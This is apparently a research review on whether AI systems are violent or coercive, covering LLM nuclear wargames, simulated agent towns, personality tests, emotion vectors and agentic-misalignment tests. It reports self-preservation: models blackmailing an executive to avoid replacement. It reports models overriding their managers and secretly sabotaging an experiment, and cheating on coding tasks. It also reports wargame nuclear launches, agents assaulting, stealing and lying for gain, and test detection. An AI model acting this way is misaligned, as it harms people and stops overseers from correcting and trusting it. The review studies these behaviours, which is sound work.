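Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. Its median peak was 175 in the open-ended games, which means moving tactical weapons forward without firing them, and 900 in the games with a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of the games with a deadline.

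GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models, because they learned that they could safely exploit its restraint, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. Some of the models in Affonso's games made a similar switch in the last round.

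The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. One said that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that survival required "decisive nuclear action" first. Another said that the country's leaders would be executed or imprisoned if it lost, and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the briefings. But Claude's and Gemini's average moves were close to 190 both with and without deadlines, while GPT-5.2's average rose from 78 to 200 with them.

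Payne suggests that post-training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than a ban on it. Human raters reward a model for harmless answers, so it learns to avoid escalation until holding back looks bad enough. If he is right, a developer who tested the model only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was safe.

### Accidents, and concessions that nobody made

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused both of the all-out wars that GPT-5.2 started. It had chosen 725 in one and 950 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which the enemy was supposedly about to strike.

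Stopping just short of the top level of escalation is therefore still risky. If each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of an accident, a model that makes seven has a 52% chance of at least one accident. No model told its opponent about an accident, although the prompts included a reminder that it could. Several planned to exploit the confusion instead, and their opponents took the accidents as deliberate aggression, much as a tit-for-tat player treats a mistaken defection as intentional.

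In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but their mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming.

The scoring gave the models little reason to concede. The player who chose the higher number gained territory, so conceding nearly always meant losing ground. Some players were also told in their briefings that backing down would drive away allies. Threatening cities gained much less territory if nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The losses that make a settlement worthwhile in Fearon's model were also mostly missing. Payne's players lost troops and weapons, but dead civilians and ruined cities didn't count against the winner. A person playing to win might well have refused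 to concede too.

### Three explanations of the escalation

Payne thinks much of the behaviour came from the models themselves, which showed different tendencies under the same rules. The best evidence is a scenario in which allies watch to see whether a leader will stand firm. When GPT-5.2 played it against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, they reached 850 on the escalation scale and the game ended within 16 turns.

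Panda and Reddie put more weight on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and deterrence. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat must sound serious to deter anyone. They express their doubts in private meetings, which don't become training data. Much less has been written about how to calm a war down or live with a defeat. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about this, partly to improve the training data for future models.

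This is plausible, given how much training text affected the choices of Tice and colleagues' small models. But all three of Payne's models were presumably trained on the classics, so the books can't easily explain why GPT-5.2 played so differently from Claude. A model may also repeat events from its training text even when they no longer fit the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames run by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

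League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from how the war game is set up. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own aims. There were some nuclear demonstrations but no war. They then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still avoided war, this time without any nuclear demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began launching nuclear weapons.

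League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the pattern could be chance. Their game also differed from Payne's in another way, because their players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. A list with ten nuclear options on it may make those options seem normal. Set side by side, the tests so far cover three of the four combinations:

| | Moves from a list | Moves in the player's own words |
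|---|---|---|
| **The game assigns a goal** | Payne: nuclear use in nearly every game | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| **Players set their own goals** | Not yet compared | League and Dawson, first two versions: no nuclear attacks |

### An experiment that would separate them

League and Dawson propose running all four combinations with the same version of one model and the same scenario. A few hundred games would be enough. If nuclear attacks were common in the top row and rare in the bottom row, the main cause would be the assigned goal. If they were common in the left column and rare in the right column, the main cause would be the list. If they were common in all four combinations, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the model or the scenario.

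Even then, the experiment would use only one model, so it couldn't separate the model's disposition from the effects of its training text. League and Dawson would then test several models, which would show how much they differ. Isolating the effect of the text would require a version of Tice and colleagues' method, using copies of a model that differ only in the text about war in their training data.

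If the models started nuclear wars because of the goal they were assigned, that would be only partly reassuring. It would mean that models don't start nuclear wars when they choose their own aims. But people mostly use AI systems by giving them goals, and the orthogonality thesis gives reason to worry about a system that turns to extreme violence because somebody told it to win.

### Comparing models with human players

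A fair test of whether models are more violent than people would put both in the same game. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show this. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 isn't a fair comparison either, because people also behave more recklessly in a game than in office.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected their behavior. The models also did not act differently when the researchers varied the opponent's character. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is not a guide to current systems.

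A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), finds no such simple gap. Six models played four simulations that American universities had already run with groups of MBA students. Three were international crises, over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was a wildfire in the United States. In each round, each player chose one economic, one security and one political action from a short list, and the researchers rated the severity of the actions on a six-step scale.

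The severity of the students' choices was around the middle of the models' range. The students and the models all chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but Gemini, Claude and Mistral increased more sharply while ChatGPT stayed fairly steady. Gemini was the most similar to the students, choosing the same action in 54% of first-round decisions and 33% of second-round ones.

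The study provides little evidence about killing, because the human participants were students rather than generals and a severe action in these games could be a trade sanction. But it is a reason to distrust what models write about their own choices. All six models justified their actions mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the actions became harsher.

### The same crisis told differently

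*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, May 2026) found that eight leading models behaved differently depending on how a crisis was presented. The models played 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. In each game, six players, including Greenland, chose simultaneously among eight actions in each of five rounds. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell back nearly to its normal level, at least in English.

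*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language used to describe a single crisis. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons, its rival Beta had none, and a launch would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike.

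Each model saw three situations, in which Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or already certain to win. It played each one 30 times in each of four languages. These are the percentages of launches in English and Japanese for five of the models:

| | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Level: English | Level: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
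| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 10 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The Claude models and Gemini Pro were more restrained in Japanese, though often not when they were losing. GPT-5.2 and three of the four models not shown launched almost every time. The fourth, Gemini Flash 3, launched in at least two-thirds of its games in every language and situation.

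The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent asked Sonnet about the winning position in English, it launched in 93% of games if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often wrote about moral duty and millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned.

One possible reason is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims. The language has everyday words for the pianos, streetcars and trees that survived the bomb. If this is the reason, it would support Panda and Reddie's view that escalation depends partly on models' training text. But Touchent can't inspect that text to check. Subtle differences in wording could also contribute, because Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts.

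The three Claude models also give a small test of whether capability reduces violence. Averaged over the three situations in English, Haiku, the smallest, launched in 17% of games, Sonnet in 77% and Opus, the largest, in 30%. Launches neither rose nor fell steadily with size. Opus differed more in when it launched, never doing so when it was level or ahead, but doing so in nine games out of ten when it had no other way to win. It seems to have used violence only when it was useful, rather than being gentler.

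GPT-5.2's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it has a peaceful character. Opponents could bully it in Payne's open-ended games, but in Touchent's game it launched a strike against a defenceless country that it had already beaten. Touchent's game had an assigned goal, a final round and no retaliation, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a town to live in and left them to decide whether to be violent, whereas wargames are about violence from the start. The study had five copies of the town, each with ten agents, which were meant to run for 15 days. A different model controlled all the agents in each of four towns, and the fifth town mixed the four models.

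The towns had more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could pass laws. Agents had to keep up their energy or die, and recharging cost credits. Each started with three credits and could earn more by describing its achievements and winning the others' votes. An agent could also punch someone, steal up to ten credits at a time or set fire to a building. The descriptions of these three actions labeled them criminal.

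The towns had very different histories. The table shows how many of each model's ten agents survived in its own town, and how many violations its agents committed per 100 actions there and in the mixed town:

| | Survivors in own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
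| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

There were no punches, thefts or arson in the Claude town. Its agents voted constantly, with 98% of their votes in favour, and passed laws such as a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In the Grok town, two agents were punching each other within hours of the start. About an hour later, a third agent robbed one of them, and the victim threatened revenge. Everyone was dead within about four days. In the Gemini town, crime rose steadily for the whole 15 days, but everyone survived.

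The number of deaths isn't a measure of violence, because agents died only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. An assault couldn't kill an agent, though stealing its credits could leave it unable to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they all died. They didn't cooperate, never voted, and failed to look after themselves.

The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents sometimes lied for gain. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 such lies, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had some. Each repetition counted separately, so the 18 lies came from only a handful of episodes. Even so, they show that an agent can avoid violence and still exploit others.

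### What changed in the mixed town

The fifth town had ten agents: two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini. Only three survived. The agents committed 237 violations, but the number levelled off instead of rising until the end, as it had in the Gemini town.

The Grok agents changed most in the mixed town, where their violation rate was less than a tenth of the rate in their own town. Claude's rate rose slightly. A Claude agent called Kade had committed no violations in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

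Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that how an agent behaves depends partly on its neighbours. Kade's story fits that conclusion well and looks much like retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The fall in Grok's rate is harder to interpret because Grok ran all ten roles in the Grok town but only three of them in the mixed town. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Flora and Anchor, two of the agents in the Grok town's first fights, so some of the improvement could have come from the change in Grok's roles.

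Agents that ran on the same model also behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. Neither the model nor the role was enough to predict what an agent would do. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third, Anchor, committed three, even though it was instructed to create conflict and given physical confrontations as a suggestion.

### How far to trust the towns

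Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published figures from one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was the same every time, while the numbers varied. The results are therefore better evidence that large differences can arise than of how large those differences usually are.

The models weren't equally strong either. The researchers tried to match them by cost, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-range Anthropic model, GPT-5-mini is one of OpenAI's small models, and the version of Grok they used doesn't reason before it answers. Claude's good record could therefore reflect greater capability, different training or both. Gemini and Grok had similar rates of violation, but only Gemini's town survived, so whatever kept its agents alive didn't make them peaceful.

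The designers also decided what counted as a crime and how tempting it was. They told agents that they could gain influence by asserting "social dominance" over others, for example by punching them, but also that physical violence was a crime. One role was to gather secrets and "take what you can". An agent that punched someone was breaking the town's law, but it was also following the designers' suggestion. No agent could be physically hurt, so a model that treated the town as a game might behave differently if it controlled a robot.

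The same version of Claude Sonnet that kept a town free of crime for 15 days also launched nuclear weapons in 97% of Touchent's English games when it was losing. Agents in the town were told to live, explore and thrive, and violence was labelled as a crime. In the board game, the goal was to win, and the instructions didn't mention right and wrong. This difference fits League and Dawson's suspicion about goals, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to prove it.

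Akkil and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a model's character alone. Instructions can fail after days of pressure from other agents, but software can block an action regardless of what the agent decides. The town's software already enforced some minor rules, such as letting agents vote only while they were in the town hall. The designers could also have removed the ability to start fires, so that no agent, including Flora, could burn anything down.

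## Tests of AI temperament and of behaviour under threat

Games and simulated towns give only indirect evidence of a model's temperament, because its behaviour depends heavily on the rules and the other players. Researchers have also given language models questionnaires like those psychologists often use to measure a person's temperament. Other tests look inside models for patterns that resemble emotions, or put a model in a situation where harming a person would achieve its goal.

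### How models describe themselves

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. The two most relevant to violence are agreeableness, a tendency to be cooperative and altruistic, and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant moods.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers were consistent. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests, repeating each question under 1,250 combinations of wording and invented life story. A consistent model that sounded agreeable on one questionnaire under a given combination would also sound agreeable on the other. In the versions of Meta's Llama 2 without post-training, the average correlation between the two questionnaires was about zero. In the largest post-trained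 version it was about 0.8, and in GPT-4o it was 0.9. Post-training was the clearest predictor of consistent answers, followed by size.

More agreeable people tend to be less aggressive. In most of the larger post-trained models, more agreeable answers likewise went with lower scores for physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. But this only compares one questionnaire with another. A model could answer both consistently as a gentle character and still behave aggressively.

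Most models' answers to personality tests now suggest a gentle temperament. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), modern models consistently score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Early ones such as GPT-3 often had raised scores on the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism (manipulation for long-term gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). But *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a study in which GPT models still scored above the human average on Machiavellianism and narcissism despite their safety training.

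Post-training seems to account for part of the gentleness. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small raw models with their post-trained versions, which scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and a full standard deviation lower on neuroticism.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models on the Dark Triad, using about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. The models scored highest on Machiavellianism and lower on narcissism. Most scored close to zero on psychopathy, but Mistral Large 3 scored fairly high. The models were therefore more inclined to manipulate than to act callously or on impulse, which loosely matches the distinction between cold and hot aggression. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models score lower than people.

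### Answers that suit the occasion

The same seven models answered differently when the prompt said the test was part of a job application. When the job was at a psychological treatment centre, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all of them scored lower on psychopathy. When the job was a senior post that involved decisions harmful to employees, most scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. Neither prompt included instructions on how to answer. When Popa and colleagues told the models to project a ruthless profile for the senior post, most models' scores on those two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points.

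People also fake personality tests to get a job, but they usually have an underlying personality. It is less clear which of a model's profiles is the real one. Serapio-García and colleagues could set the level of each trait by adding adjectives such as "a bit cooperative" or "extremely cooperative" to the prompt. The answers a model gives without such instructions may just describe the character that post-training taught it to present.

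### Self-description and behaviour

If the scores measured temperament, they should predict how a model behaves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models tasks that tested risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and readiness to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its agreeableness score but made it no more likely to give way. Some large models matched the human direction more often, with the largest Qwen model doing so on 82% of links.

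One objection is that questionnaires written for people don't suit machines. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing reasonable requests or adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. Then 151 people and three AI judges rated samples of the models' actual replies. The people's ratings agreed fairly well with the AI judges', with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the people's ratings, so they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. Errors in the ratings can't explain this, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were possible even with those errors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model,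 but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

Contreras suggests that post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making it behave like one. None of the behaviour in these two studies was violent, so self-reported hostility could still predict aggression. But a high agreeableness score is weak evidence that a model is gentle. Better evidence has to come from what happens inside models and from what they do.

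### Finding emotions inside a model

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

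A vector found this way might only detect emotional words. To check, the researchers wrote a message in which a user says they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, before the model began its reply.

The researchers also steered the model by artificially strengthening or weakening a vector while the model ran. When they strengthened the vector for a pleasant emotion as the model read about a possible task, the model became more likely to choose that task, showing that the vectors influence its choices.

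*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar emotion vectors in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, so they are not unique to Claude. In both models, the main difference between the vectors corresponded closely to how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83.

### Desperation, anger and blackmail

Anthropic tested whether these patterns affect harmful behaviour using a scenario from its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, where AI agents act against the people they work for. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios.

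The "desperate" vector became very active as the model reasoned that it had only minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails. Steering showed that desperation was a cause of the blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that strengthening "desperate" while weakening "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the other way reduced it to zero.

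A moderate increase in anger produced more blackmail, but a large increase led the model to reveal the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its own leverage. Blackmail is instrumental aggression, because the model uses the threat to avoid being replaced. Exposing the affair hurts the executive and gains the model nothing, so it looks more like reactive aggression.

Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, possibly because nervousness had been restraining the model. Payne similarly suggested that a machine that feels no horror at nuclear weapons may lack one of the things that restrain people from using them. Removing every unpleasant emotion from a machine might therefore make it more dangerous.

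A model's tone does not always reveal these states. In a separate experiment with programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, strengthening the "desperate" state made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning was calm and methodical. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide the underlying state.

### How far this resembles human drives

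Goldenberg and Gross don't think these patterns are emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions, prepares their body to act, and lasts for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where a vector affects what the model writes much as any other part of the context does. They also point out that the same emotion produces variable patterns in human brains, so a single consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what the word means.

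This objection matters more to whether a model feels anything than to whether it will hurt someone. A guard who strikes people when threatened is dangerous even without feeling fear. Claude had learned a connection between threat and coercion, although Pinker and Rafizadeh expect machines to lack our drives because machines didn't evolve. Anthropic traces the vectors to pre-training and says post-training changes how readily each one becomes active. The engineers of a language model therefore have to find and weaken whatever turns threats into attacks, because they can't just leave it out.

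The resemblance to people is still limited. Steering induces desperation artificially, so it shows what desperation can do, not how often the model would become desperate in ordinary work. The vectors also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next piece of text rather than a lasting mood, so they give little evidence of anything like a grudge. And the study looked for emotions, not for hunger, lust or a wish for status, the sort of drives Pinker blames for human attempts to dominate.

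### Coercion with and without an emotion

A model can also choose blackmail because it calculates that blackmail serves its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it could not do so if it were decommissioned, so it should use the executive's affair against him. It wrote that this "could be considered blackmail". Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning.

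The 2025 study found such behaviour in models from across the industry, in scenarios that also included corporate espionage and murder. Kutasov and colleagues report an average rate of 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The early Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was also 22%, but this is a coincidence.

The researchers wrote scenarios that gave the model a strong goal, a threat to it and an obvious way to do harm, a combination few real offices would provide, so these rates don't estimate how often an AI system would blackmail its users. The tests also don't show whether models are more coercive than humans, because nobody has published a rate for people in the same position.

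Newer Claude models do much better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% on these tests, and Anthropic says its models stopped blackmailing people in testing from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, according to The Jerusalem Post. However, a perfect score can mean that a model has learned the test, and Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. As a result, Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed almost nobody, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

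Models other than Claude have also shown low rates of blackmail and lethal choices. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a slightly modified version of the tests, run on several small models trained to have a particular character and on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. No model blackmailed anyone, and only 2 of 1,676 samples contained a lethal choice. Because gpt-oss-20b didn't blackmail anyone either, this result can't show that character training made the other models less coercive. In one example, two of the character-trained models sent confidential documents to an outsider, while gpt-oss-20b declined to.

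### New failures in the models of 2026

By mid-2026 the blackmail scenario was no longer a very informative test for the best Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways recent models might act against people's wishes. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its managers overrule it. The study tested each of 12 models on this scenario 20 times.

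Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered and told the team what it had done 13 times, GPT-5.5 seven times and Grok 4.3 three times.

This scenario shows that some models will override a human decision when they think they are right, although it involves no violence, harm or threats. That could matter a great deal if the decision were about switching them off. Disabling an off switch would still be worrying if the system told its managers it had done so.

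AI models can also do harm by obeying. In another scenario, a company founder has paid himself money that belongs to the investors, and asks an AI agent to help with the paperwork. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors misleading figures and removed a record of the payment, refusing only when the founder asked it to falsify board minutes. In another run, it warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The first run shows that a model can be gentle with its user and still harm other people, which a test of whether models turn on their users would miss.

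Lynch and colleagues advise against using their figures to rank models, because they searched for failures and tailored the scenarios to some of the models they studied. The sample is also small, so a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time, by the usual 95% margin of error.

### Do models know they are being tested?

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five, and no other company's model did so in more than two. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. A model can also detect a test without mentioning it, so even the runs with no such remark may not show how it would behave in a real office.

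If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. A model that thinks it is being assessed has a reason to behave well, in which case the test will understate the danger. But a model may instead treat the scenario as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually does. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude. If part of the misbehaviour was storytelling, the test overstates how often the model would do harm if it took the stakes seriously.

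Treating a situation as fiction is not a reliable safeguard, though. An agent with access to an email account could mistake a real situation for a story and send a threat to a real person.

### Training a character

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive the people it works for or secretly sabotage their tasks, and to behave the same "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

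Publishing a description of how a model should behave doesn't make the model follow it. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of turning principles into behaviour, and their results suggest what makes a model less coercive. They attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models to training in which nearly all the examples of good behaviour came from ordinary chats, and very few from agents that could use tools such as email. In an unfamiliar role, the models fell back on what pre-training had taught them about AI.

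The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This only reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this text reduced it to about 1%.

They got a similar result with only one twenty-eighth as much text by using very different training examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better, and without this step the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Advising a user is quite unlike acting as an agent, so the improvement is less likely to be a memorised response to the test. This model also did better on a broader assessment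 of its behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs behaving well, then gave them light post-training. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Some showed a character setting boundaries and staying composed in ordinary difficult conversations. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that training text about well-behaved AIs improves a model's choices. The benefit also survived later training with rewards.

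The character and the model may still not be quite the same. After this training, and even in Claude Opus 4.5, answers to "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?" differed. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the character. Their tests can't rule out situations in which it would drop the character altogether.

### Narrow training that makes a model hostile

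Training can also produce hostility that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training examples contained no threats or insults. Yet in conversations unrelated to code, the model began to give malicious advice, act deceptively and say that AI should enslave humans.

The researchers checked whether training on flawed code was enough to cause this hostility. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment* for the research organisation FAR.AI, one of them explains that secure code had no such effect, and that insecure code had almost none if the user in the examples had asked for it and given a reason. The hostility therefore came from training on examples of secretly harming a user who trusted the model. The model still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its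 safety training.

Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London trained models on other narrow datasets, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and also found broad misalignment, at higher rates than in models trained on insecure code.

One explanation is that a model learns characters during pre-training. If it then practises harming its users, it could learn to play the sort of character who has that habit and many other bad ones, rather than learning only the specific habit. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal features that correspond to a malicious character. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the activity of these features predicts the hostile behaviour, and changing the features changes the behaviour.

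Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain why a model would learn a generally bad character instead of one narrow bad habit. A generally bad model fits the training examples better than one that is bad in only one way, and its badness is more stable. They could get a model to learn the narrow habit alone only by penalizing it during training for changing in other ways.

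The same mechanism could work in reverse. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, suggests that training a model in a narrow kind of good behaviour may improve its behaviour in general. The advice experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 looks like an example. Intelligence therefore doesn't automatically make machines gentler than people, or more violent. The same network can acquire either character, and fairly small amounts of text can determine which.

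### Capability or training?

Training explains the differences in these models' readiness to do harm better than capability does. The best evidence comes from experiments that compared a model before and after further training. Different sets of training examples reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to between 19% and 1%. None of the examples were meant to make the model more capable. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile without making it larger.

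Comparisons between models show no steady trend with capability, which suggests that more intelligence does not by itself make models gentler or more ruthless. Claude Opus 4, which was larger and more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, was more prone to agentic misalignment, but Claude Opus 4.5, more capable than either, had a rate of zero. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, four successive versions of Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, interfered with the experiment in 8, 13, 2 and 5 out of 20 runs respectively. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did.

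A research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), reports that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model, because responsibility was spread among them. It also reports that only replacing the underlying model made much difference. Models differ in both capability and training, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

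Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own small and medium-sized models. The company has applied the methods to larger models and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models grow. A more capable model might also be better at recognising tests, which would make its good results harder to interpret.

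Capability and temperament aren't fully separate, because developers produce both by training. Much recent progress in reasoning comes from rewarding models for completing tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that such training can also cause broad misalignment in reasoning models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating. A company trying only to make a model better at its work could therefore also make it more hostile.

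## The record of AI systems in real use

A model that behaves well in a laboratory may do so only because it has recognised the test. Records of ordinary use reduce that problem, though *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes cases in which Google's Gemini mistook a genuine request for a test and adjusted its answer. These records also cover far more conversations than any experiment, with real money, reputations and sometimes lives at stake.

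Records of AI systems in real use have no controls, since nobody can rerun a real event with a different model. They rarely show how many conversations passed without trouble, and people mostly report what shocked them.

### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, which runs its own monitor, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures harm per use. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, many of which happened earlier. A large group comes from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

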